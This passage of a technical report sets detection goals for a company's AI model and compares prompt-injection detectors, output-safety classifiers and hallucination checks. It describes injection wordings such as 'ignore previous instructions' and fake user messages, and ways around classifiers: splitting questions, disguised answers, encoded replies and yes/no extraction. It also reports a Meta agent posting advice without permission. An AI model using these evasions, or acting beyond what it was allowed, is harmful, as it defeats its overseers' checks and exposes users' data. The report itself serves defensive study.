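In a test on 35,700 texts with injections and 700 clean ones, covering seven language tasks such as spam detection and summarising, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of the attacks in any combination of tasks and raised one false alarm. With an ordinary bait model, the same method flagged between 1% and 10% of clean texts, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of attacks that an optimiser had refined. One false alarm in 700 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of nearly 0.7%. At that rate, the company would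 get almost 7,000 false alerts a day even if it screened only one text per request.

The method is weaker when the attacker wants the model to do the user's own task badly. If the assistant is sorting spam from other messages, an attacker who wants a message marked "not spam" doesn't need to plant a new instruction, so the bait model has none to follow.

DataSentinel's results on short texts also didn't carry over to agents. When He et al. ran it on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks posing as important messages succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 33% without a defence. DataSentinel is a rival to their own method, though they say they used the configuration its developers recommend.

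### Reading the model's internal state

As a model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a detector that looks for patterns in them. Abdelnabi and colleagues' probe, TaskTracker, records the activations once after the user's request and again after the model has also read the retrieved document. It subtracts the first set from the second, and a simple classifier determines whether the difference suggests a new task. The probe therefore measures how the model reacts to a text and doesn't have to judge whether the text is malicious.

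Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a detector on encyclopedia paragraphs with ordinary tasks planted in them, then tested it on kinds of attack absent from the training data. On six models, its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen text with an injection scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

A detector with a high AUC can still have poor recall at the low false-positive rates that a large deployment needs. If the scores of clean and injected texts follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 corresponds to 83% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 16% recall at a rate of 0.001%.

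*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) objects that TaskTracker was trained and tested on data from the same source datasets. This is only partly true of the 2024 test, which also included paragraphs and attacks from collections not used in training. But the concern is reasonable. According to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), Fomin found that classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUC when tested on a dataset left entirely out of training.

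Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a more basic flaw in the standard evaluation of these probes. They could separate attacks from clean text with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only each text's length and position in the conversation. Probes trained in the usual way flagged 92–98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to 3–16%. With the threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These results come from applications that the probe had seen in training. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but detection varied by model and by how they set the threshold.

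Probes also need access to the model's internals. If the company rents its model from a provider and sees only text, the provider would have to run the probe.

### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the defence that He and colleagues propose, examines the action instead of the text. It tests whether the agent would still request the same tool call if the documents it had read sounded less like orders. For each step of a task, it works like this:

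1. The agent reads everything as usual and proposes a tool call, which the software holds.
2. Another language model rewrites the untrusted text. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. The same agent receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten text, and proposes its next step again. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small, harmless differences from accumulating.
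4. If the second proposal contains the same call, the software runs it. If it contains the same tool with different details, a language model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. If the tool is missing, the software blocks the call.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the supplier's invoice with the white text. On the first reading, the assistant might propose emailing the contract to an outside address. On the second, it reads only that the invoice contains a statement about sending the contract, and it will probably just write the summary. The software then blocks the email.

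On AgentDojo, none of the 882 attacks succeeded against AttriGuard with any of four attack wordings, on either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. These results do not directly measure recall, because many of the attacks would have failed even without AttriGuard.

The share of harmless tasks that the agent still completes is a rough measure of false alarms. It fell from 60% to 54% with Llama and rose from 58% to 67% with Gemini, though with only 92 tasks, neither change is precise. Llama's drop was larger on the travel tasks, at about 20 percentage points. Some of these tasks need up to 18 tool calls, and Llama's choices varied between the two readings even without an attack. The average time per task under attack rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama.

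AttriGuard doesn't cover attacks that change only what the assistant writes, such as by biasing a summary. It also excludes cases where the user lets an outside document decide the action. If an employee tells the assistant to do everything on a supplier's to-do list, an attacker can add an item, and both readings will lead to the same tool call.

### Fifteen detectors on the same tool outputs

Liu's October 2026 study is the newest independent comparison. It tests fifteen detectors on text that agents receive from their tools, using the AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA benchmarks. Of the three, τ-bench is the closest to the company assistant because it simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. BIPIA contains emails, tables and programming answers with planted attacks.

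To get harmless examples, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each AgentDojo and τ-bench task, without any attacks or a language model. He then inserted attacks and ran the same calls again. If an output changed, he labeled it injected.

The table gives results for seven of the detectors. The false-positive figures use each detector's default threshold, and recall uses the threshold that produces a 1% false-positive rate on that benchmark.

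| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
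| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A company choosing a detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. These inputs included none of the attacks in the BIPIA test, but they contained the same kinds of emails and tables that surround the test attacks.

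PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52% of those in its training data and 56% of those that weren't. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no attack text from any of the three in the training data that could be searched. It was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. The format of the training examples seems to matter more than which attacks they contain.

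False alarms were more predictable. A detector that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo usually did so on τ-bench as well. False alarm rates on emails and web pages were poor predictors of the rates on these benchmarks. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 67% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

Liu also gave two general-purpose language models the user's request and the tool output, and asked whether the output contained instructions for the assistant to do something else. The models caught 54–78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. On BIPIA, almost every detector except PIGuard missed most injected instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task.

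All the attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts he used for scoring, which favours the detectors. He discloses that an AI assistant wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under his direction. The code is public, so others can check the results.

Even the best false-positive results are consistent with thousands of false flags a day at the company's scale. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model raised no false alarms on 1,872 harmless outputs from the two agent benchmarks, but by the rule of three, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.16%. If each request brings in three texts, as the kettle request did, the assistant reads 3,000,000 texts a day, and a rate of 0.16% would produce 4,800 false flags.

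### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, defeated 12 published defences. Many had looked strong against fixed attacks. Recall on a fixed test set is therefore best read as an upper limit, which is how Liu describes his own results.

One response has been to include such attacks in the evaluation of new defences. He and colleagues adapted the method of Nasr and colleagues and gave the attacker a description of the defence, feedback after each attempt, and 200 attempts at each of 61 AgentDojo cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of cases in which the attacker succeeded was:

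| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| PromptArmor | 0.0% | 29.5% |
| MELON | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 6.6% |

He and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove instructions from documents, and MELON, another detector. The attacker succeeded against AttriGuard in four of 61 cases (6.6%), but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 16%. With Llama, the attacker succeeded in six cases. He and colleagues designed both AttriGuard and this version of the attack, so an outside team might find weaknesses they missed.

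Other defenders try to limit the damage without recognising the attack. CaMeL, which also predates the work of Nasr and colleagues, plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, so text in an invoice cannot add a step. In tests by He and colleagues, no fixed attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent running on Gemini completed only 38% of harmless tasks with it, compared with 58% without a defence. Liu recommends using a detector as a filter alongside such defences.

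The attacker in this experiment has complete knowledge, which He et al. consider unlikely in practice. An attacker who sends invoices to the company has less information. An attacker who can keep sending messages and reading the replies gets some feedback, but the failed attempts may leave traces across many sessions.

### One objective for attempts and another for hijacks

A hijack is an attempt that changes what the assistant does, whether it ends as a near miss or as realised harm. The number of attempts alone is a poor measure of danger because attempts can far outnumber hijacks. Of 882 attempts on the undefended Gemini model, 13 succeeded with the "ignore previous instructions" wording and 291 with the fake message from the user.

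*BASIS* (2026) makes a similar distinction inside the model, using one probe to detect an injection and another to detect a breach. A company can make the same distinction by writing a separate objective for each.

A company needs to know how often the tool outputs in its own traffic contain an attack, and it would have to estimate this base rate from audits. Benchmarks cannot provide it because their designers choose how many attacks to include. In one of Liu's AgentDojo sets, for example, 42% of the tool outputs contained an attack that Liu had inserted.

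Suppose that, based on the audits, an estimated 300 of the 3,000,000 texts the assistant reads each day contain an injection attempt, and two of these attempts hijack the assistant. Suppose it also sends 8,000 emails a day, in addition to its 2,000 refunds.

| Field | Attempts | Hijacks |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An outside text contains an instruction meant for the model | An outside text causes an email or refund that the user did not ask for, or changes its recipient or amount |
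| Unit | One text that the assistant reads, 3,000,000 a day | One email or refund call, 10,000 a day |
| Recall at a stated false-positive rate | At least 60%, while flagging at most 1% of harmless texts | At least 95%, while flagging at most 0.2% of proper calls |
| Time limit | One hour | Before the tool runs |
| Alert budget | 20 senders or documents a day | 30 calls a day |
| Action | Record the flag in the trace; staff check the sources with the most flags and block those that are malicious | Hold the call until a member of staff approves or cancels it; isolate the text that caused it |
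| Owner | Head of security | Head of security |
| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or detector changes | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or the detector changes |

The objective for attempts is loose because the detectors are unreliable. Only three of the fifteen detectors in Liu reached 60% recall on both agent benchmarks at a 1% false-positive rate: Horizon-Labs, Wolf Defender and the smaller Prompt Guard 2. At that false-positive rate, the company would get about 30,000 false flags a day alongside 180 true ones. Blocking every flagged text would disrupt about 3% of all requests, and there would be too many flagged texts for people to read. Grouping the flags by source makes them usable. Forty flags from one new supplier might be an attack, or the detector might always misread that supplier's invoice layout, and a person can find out by opening one.

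At the objective set for hijacks, the detector would produce about 20 false alerts and two true ones a day, which would take roughly an hour to read. It has to check every email and refund, including those where no text was flagged. If it checked only flagged traces, its recall would probably not exceed the first detector's 60%. A test like AttriGuard's would also slow the assistant down, which is easier to accept for a refund than for a simple question. The company would have to measure on its own traffic whether such a test can stay below a 0.2% false-positive rate, and the results with Llama on travel tasks suggest that it might not.

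Testing the second objective requires planting more than 300 invoices, because an injection counts only if it would have changed the assistant's action. If the model follows a third of the injections, testers need about 900 attempts to produce 300 hijacks, and if it follows 1.5%, they need 20,000. The detector passes if it catches at least 292 of the 300 hijacks, which shows with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 95%.

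Attacks tuned to the detector need a separate test and a lower pass mark. In the experiment by He and colleagues, AttriGuard stopped the attacker in 57 of 61 cases (93%) with one model and 55 of 61 (90%) with the other. Averaging such results with those from fixed attacks would overstate how well the detector works against a determined attacker.

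## Harmful and false output

The assistant can do harm through its replies alone, even without an attacker. Company policy may forbid some content no matter who asks, such as instructions for disabling the safety cut-off in a kettle. Other replies are harmful because of who reads them or what came earlier in the conversation. Some are false but read well, such as the assurance that the warranty covers water damage. A classifier can often recognise forbidden content from the reply alone, but it needs the conversation to judge harm in context and the facts to judge whether a statement is false.

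### From a written policy to a classifier

An output classifier is a model that reads a reply and estimates the probability that it breaks a policy. Its developers don't have to wait for real violations to train it, because they can generate examples from the policy. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe how they did this for a small open classifier:

1. They start from a written policy, which they call a constitution. It has 46 rules divided into 2,940 subcategories, and covers harmless subjects as well as harmful ones.
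2. They take requests from every part of the policy, including harmless requests that use the vocabulary of harmful ones.
3. Several language models answer the requests. Models with weaker safety training supply the harmful replies that a well-behaved model would refuse to write.
4. Each reply gets a label, and each harmful reply also gets an onset, the character where the harm begins. If a reply opens with a refusal and then gives the procedure anyway, the onset is the start of the procedure.
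5. They train the classifier to give low scores before the onset and high scores after it.

The first round of training used 478,532 replies, of which 30% were harmful. Harmless replies on sensitive subjects are essential, because a classifier trained only on the forbidden replies about a subject would learn to block the whole subject. For example, the company's policy might forbid instructions for disabling the cut-off but allow an explanation of what it does, and both replies would mention the same parts.

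### Checking a reply while the model writes it

The simplest approach is to check the finished reply. But chat assistants usually show text as the model produces it, so the customer may have read the whole reply before the company can withdraw it. If the company holds the text back until the check is complete, every customer waits longer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes this choice between withdrawing replies late and delaying them.

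A streaming classifier instead scores the reply after each token, so it has less text to judge. A reply that begins "To disable the cut-off, you would first need" might continue with a list of tools, or with "to accept that you will void the warranty, and we advise against it". Lenin and colleagues point out that streaming adds two errors to the usual misses and false alarms. The classifier can stop a reply that would have been harmless, or stop a harmful one after the customer has seen the harmful part.

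Lenin and colleagues' classifier stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. The first rule catches very short harmful replies, and the second catches replies that turn harmful gradually. Averaging scores over a long stretch of text would prevent some false alarms, but they warn that it cannot catch a harmful reply of one to three tokens. Few test sets contain replies that short, so missing them barely changes the overall score.

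The classifier's first version had a worse fault, because it had learned to judge the question instead of the answer. In a test on pairs of replies to the same question, one safe and one harmful, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. The cause was the training data, in which 98% of the harmful replies were harmful from the first token, so the classifier could do well without using anything beyond the question. A second round of training added 106,043 replies, including many that turn harmful midway. This training, combined with averaging the weights of the old and new models, cut false positives by 38% on six public test sets. A company can run the same test on any classifier it buys by writing a few hundred pairs of safe and harmful replies, with both replies in a pair answering the same question.

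Measuring how late a classifier intervenes is harder than measuring its recall. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tests when classifiers intervene on 813 harmful replies, but its labels mark only the sentence where the harm starts. The timing is therefore accurate only to about a sentence, and that sentence might contain the whole harmful instruction.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) established this way of training from a written policy. One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the reply as it streamed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use.

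Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, then found two ways around it. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless fragments, such as functions in a program, and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it.

The 2026 system evaluates each reply together with the conversation that led to it. It works in two stages to save computing power. First, a probe of the model's activations scores every exchange, using almost no computation. When the score is high enough, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one only triggers a second check.

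To measure robustness, Anthropic paid people to look for attacks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the older design |
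|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, retested | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final 2026 system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The gain in robustness is less certain, since one vulnerability is very little evidence. If the final system were as weak as the older design, a test of this size would still find one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The guarded models also differed, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between tests. Experts outside the paid programme found attacks that worked on every question against the two-stage system that had no probe, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

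The headline comparison of 0.38% with 0.05% also overstates the drop in refusals, because the older design refused only 0.073% when retested. At 0.05%, the company assistant would have 500 interrupted replies a day. Anthropic's classifiers cover one narrow subject that ordinary customers rarely raise. A company policy that also covers insults, medical advice and dangerous repairs would have many more borderline cases.

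### Open classifiers on other people's tests

Anthropic's classifiers are not public, so most companies would have to use an open one. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested four open classifiers on 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same aim. Google's Gemma 4 31B answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones.

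Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. The table shows recall on the indirect versions, with separate figures for those Gemma answered at least once in eight tries and those it never answered.

| Classifier | Recall on requests that Gemma refused | Recall on requests that Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
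| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Missing a request that the model would refuse anyway does little harm, so the right-hand column matters more. Both Gemma and the classifiers seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm and so to miss harmful requests that are worded mildly.

Training can reduce the problem. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, and its recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 98% in a held-out test. But it then flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had learned to associate indirect wording with harm. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data cut those false alarms to 1.1%, with recall at 89%.

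A good score on public test sets may not carry over to new prompts either. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was right on 91.0% of public prompts but only 33.8% of newly written ones. Young suspects that the public prompts were in the model's training data. However, there were only 145 new prompts, and they may have been harder because many were disguised as business or research requests. Another classifier, Granite Guardian 3.2, scored only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones.

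Karne and Young both tested the models on requests. A reply that spells out dangerous steps may be easier to recognise than a vague question, so the same models could do better on replies. The available results on replies come from developers of rival products. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of harmful replies. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which used a different test set, it caught 31% and flagged 5% of the harmless replies. At the company's scale, that false-positive rate would interrupt 50,000 replies a day.

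These results cannot be ranked against Anthropic's because its testers counted successful attack methods on one subject, while the open tests counted individual texts on many subjects.

### Harm that no single message contains

Suppose a customer tells the assistant on Monday that he can't see a reason to go on. On Thursday, in a new session, he asks whether he can transfer his kettle's warranty to his sister because he won't be needing it. Together, the messages suggest that he may be suicidal. A classifier that processes only Thursday's message would classify it as routine, and the assistant's cheerful instructions for the transfer would break no content policy.

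The two messages together are worrying because weak signs can add up. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a kind of message is five times as common among those people as among everyone else. One such message raises the probability from 0.15% to 0.7%. Four raise it to 48% if each is independent evidence. In practice the messages overlap in meaning, so the true probability would be lower, but still far above what any one message could justify.

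A detector can only combine evidence it still has. It can reread the whole conversation within a session, but to combine evidence across sessions, the company must store either the old messages or a risk score for each account, both of which are sensitive personal data. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep the company's safeguards reliable in long conversations and across separate chats. OpenAI also admits that its classifier let through some content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated the severity.

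OpenAI later reported over 95% reliability in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. This figure measures how well the model responded, not a detector's recall.

### How far to trust the base rates

Besides the 0.15% of weekly users, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both figures are higher than its corresponding estimates for possible psychosis or mania. One person can show several kinds of distress, so adding the categories together would count some people more than once.

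These numbers come without margins of error, and small measurement errors matter when cases are so rare. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, a classifier that catches every case but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless messages would give an estimate about twice the true rate. If it missed half the real cases and wrongly flagged no harmless messages, the estimate would be half the true rate.

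ChatGPT users may also differ from the company's customers, since people probably confide less in a shop's AI assistant. Suppose 200,000 accounts use the company's assistant in a week, and a detector has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate per account.

| Assumed share of accounts at risk | Accounts at risk | True alerts a week | False alerts a week | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15%, as at ChatGPT | 300 | 240 | 200 | 55% |
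| 0.015%, a tenth of that | 30 | 24 | 200 | 11% |

The detector is the same in both rows, so the company should audit a sample of its own conversations before deciding how many trained reviewers it needs.

### What theory rules out

A person can also deliberately split a harmful task across several messages. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give the example of a program that secretly records what someone types. In separate conversations, a user asks for an email inviting people to download an attachment, then a function that saves keystrokes, then a function that sends a file to a server. Each piece has harmless uses, and the user combines them outside the system.

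They also prove that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of a reply from its text alone. The argument runs like this:

1. Suppose a filter forbids some texts because of their meaning and permits others.
2. A reversible code can turn a forbidden text into a permitted one, such as a paragraph about gardening.
3. A user who knows the code tells the model to write its answer in it, then decodes the paragraph.
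4. The filter sees only gardening advice and cannot know whether this reader has the key. To be certain of stopping the forbidden text, it would have to block the paragraph.
5. The same applies to every permitted text, so a filter that never lets forbidden meaning through has to block everything.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know the code. Real models make mistakes when they disguise their answers. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks that broke up the question and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The proof doesn't cover a filter that also reads the user's instructions, which is one reason Anthropic's newer classifier reads the whole exchange.

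Reading the instructions doesn't completely solve the problem, because they may be a computer program. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can determine whether every possible program behaves in a given way. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they add that decades of trouble detecting computer viruses show how hard the problem is in practice.

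In the most extreme case, the filter permits only two replies, "yes" and "no". A user can still extract a forbidden text by asking, in separate conversations, whether its first binary digit is a one, then its second, and so on. A text of 1,000 characters would take about 8,000 conversations. No single reply reveals anything, but 8,000 questions from one account would be easy to notice. The proof applies to filters that examine one text at a time, so it does not rule out detecting the attack by monitoring accounts. A patient attacker could, however, spread the questions across many of them.

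*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters with less computing power than the model they protect. Its proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of calculation to solve. An attacker puts a harmful request in such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follows the request, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

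This assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers believe, and that the model looks for and solves them. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived. They also show that for any model there could be another whose replies are harmful but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. In that proof, harm depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can consult. Such a reply resembles a business plan whose damage becomes clear only after someone carries it out.

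Both papers rule out a guarantee that a filter will catch all harmful output, but neither estimates how often an ordinary harmful reply gets past one. An objective to "block all harmful output" is therefore impossible to meet, though 80% recall on a stated kind of traffic may be achievable. The main proofs also don't cover detectors that read the model's internal state. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as monitoring users and limiting what the model can access. For a few high-risk subjects, the company could limit the assistant to replies that staff have approved.

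### Checking answers against sources

A false statement may contain nothing that a policy forbids, so a detector has to check it against a source. In a RAG system, the obvious source is the retrieved documents. Software splits the reply into claims and gives each one to a second model with the relevant passage. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the three possible verdicts: the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither.

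Suppose the assistant says that the warranty covers water damage, but the warranty document excludes damage from liquids. The software can detect the contradiction and hold the reply. If the search fetched only the delivery terms, the verdict would be that the text neither supports nor contradicts the claim. That could mean that the assistant invented the claim or that the search missed the right page.

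The comparison can also give wrong results when the documents are wrong or out of date. If a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 but the check still uses the old policy, it will confirm an answer that says customers have 60. *HalluScan* warns that a large language model used as the judge can make up facts, just like the model it is checking.

### Asking the same question again

Some questions have no suitable source to check. A detector can then ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy measures this agreement by meaning, so "yes, it does" and "the warranty includes that" count as the same answer:

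1. The model answers the question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other.
3. The software calculates the share p of answers in each group and adds up −p × ln(p) over the groups.

The entropy is 1.03 if ten answers fall by meaning into groups of five, three and two, and zero if all ten mean the same thing. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

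Farquhar and colleagues introduced the method in its best-known form in 2024. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that entropy over meanings detects some false answers, which they call confabulations, and works on questions the detector hasn't seen before. It can miss other false answers because it detects uncertainty, and models make many errors confidently.

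A newer version, in *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), tests individual claims by checking whether each of 25 repeated answers supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. This suits long replies, where nine sentences may be right and one wrong.

The method takes a lot of compute because it always requires several answers, as *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. With ten extra answers to every request, the company assistant would generate ten million more answers a day. Researchers have since trained probes to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. These probes don't need the repeated answers but, like any probe, they need access to the model's internals.

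Neither version can catch an error that the model repeats every time, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error. The paper counts an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers are all wrong in the same way. Those 16 answers have zero entropy, as they would if they were all correct.

An error can escape detection even if the model doesn't make it every time. If the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, ten repeats will all agree about 60% of the time. The outdated refund policy would cause this kind of consistent error, because the assistant would read "60 days" before every answer. High entropy can also be a false alarm. If a customer asks for a gift idea, the assistant might give ten different but good answers.

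### The advice that exposed data at Meta

In March 2026, an employee at Meta exposed sensitive data by following flawed advice from an internal AI agent. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information, an engineer had asked a technical question on a company forum. A colleague used the agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without permission. Following that answer gave unauthorised engineers access to a large amount of data for over two hours.

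The accounts differ slightly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gives the duration as nearly two hours. Knowles (2026), in *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*, gives it as about two hours and describes the original question as a routine query to the agent itself. Meta confirmed the incident and rated it "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

A classifier for forbidden content would probably have found nothing, because technical instructions to a colleague are ordinary text in an engineering forum. A source check could have helped only if Meta had documentation that contradicted the advice, and semantic entropy only if the agent would have answered differently on another attempt.

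The more dependable evidence was in the access system, where many people suddenly gained access to data they could not open before. The employee made the change, so a monitor that watched only the agent's tool calls would have missed it. A company can reduce this risk by alerting on large changes in access rights, whoever makes them, and by requiring a second person to approve any such change that an AI system suggested.

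### An objective for each case

The company assistant needs three objectives because the event, the unit and the useful response differ for each. Suppose 50,000 of its daily replies make a claim about a warranty, price or refund.

| Field | Forbidden content | Harm in context | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A reply contains content that the written policy forbids | An account's messages over seven days suggest suicidal planning when read together | A claim about a warranty, price or refund contradicts the current company document |
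| Unit | One reply, 1,000,000 a day | One account in one week, 200,000 a week | One reply with such a claim, 50,000 a day |
| Recall at a stated false-positive rate | At least 70%, while stopping at most 0.05% of harmless replies | At least 80%, while flagging at most 0.1% of other accounts | At least 90%, while holding at most 1% of correct replies |
| Time limit | Within 20 tokens of the start of the forbidden part | Ten minutes after the message that raises the alert | Before the customer sees the reply |
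| Alert budget | 60 stopped replies a day, chosen at random for review | 40 accounts a day | 60 held replies a day, chosen at random for review |
| Action | Stop the reply and offer a member of staff | Show crisis contacts at once; a trained person reads the conversation | Replace the claim with the passage from the document, or pass the question to staff |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of customer safety | Head of customer service |
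| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, policy or classifier changes | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or detector changes | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model or documents change |

The recall target for forbidden content is the lowest because the false-positive limit is strict. Anthropic refused about 0.05% of traffic while guarding a single subject, and the open classifiers in Karne's test missed many requests even at 1%. If no classifier reaches 70% recall, the company can limit the policy to the few subjects where a harmful reply would do the most damage. The test set should consist of newly written cases, including pairs of safe and harmful replies to the same question.

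If the company's base rate for harm in context is a tenth of OpenAI's, the monitor would produce about 32 alerts a day, which is within the budget of 40 accounts a day. At OpenAI's rate it would produce about 63, and the company would need more reviewers. The ten-minute limit also requires a trained person on duty at night. Clinicians should write the planted conversations, and two of them should label each one independently.

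A monitor that meets the objective for false statements could still hold as many as 500 correct replies a day, too many for staff to read. Most of these don't need human review, because showing the customer the original passage is a good answer even when the alert is false. To keep the comparison reliable, someone has to remove each old policy from the collection on the day its replacement takes effect.

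That objective covers only claims the company has documented. When the search finds nothing relevant to a factual question, the company could use semantic entropy. If that happens 20,000 times a day, generating ten extra answers each time would add 200,000 answers a day, compared with ten million if it did so for every question. The company should test semantic entropy separately on errors that the model repeats across answers, and expect it to miss nearly all of them.

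## Data leakage through retrieval

A reply can be true and within the content policy and still be an incident if the reader isn't allowed to see the information in it. For example, a company's assistant might show an intern his colleagues' salaries, though the same reply would be fine for the head of personnel. To catch this, a detector has to compare the documents used to write the reply with the reader's access rights, so the best evidence is usually in the retrieval records.

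### From a document to a reply

A document goes through seven steps before the intern reads any of it, and data can leak because of a fault at any of them:

1. Splitting: software cuts the document into passages. Permissions belong to the whole document, so each passage needs its own copy of them. If the copy goes missing, nothing marks a row of salaries as confidential.
2. Embedding: a model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Salaries and pay scales end up close together.
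3. Indexing: a database stores the embeddings, the text and the permissions. This second copy of the collection goes out of date when somebody edits the original or loses access to it.
4. Access filtering: software removes the passages that the user has no right to read. Some systems do this only after ranking.
5. Ranking: the database sorts passages by how closely they match the question.
6. Answering: the model reads the best matches and writes a reply. It may repeat more than the question requires, or follow an instruction hidden in a passage.
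7. Display: the browser or app shows the reply. It may also load images automatically, which sends requests to other computers.

The access filter is essential because of how search systems rank documents. Arceo and Narsing (2026) point out in *Securing the Agent* that these systems rank by relevance, not authorisation, so another customer's confidential file can come first because it is the best match. Dehghantanha compares retrieval without access control to a web flaw that lets a user open someone else's record by changing the number in the address.

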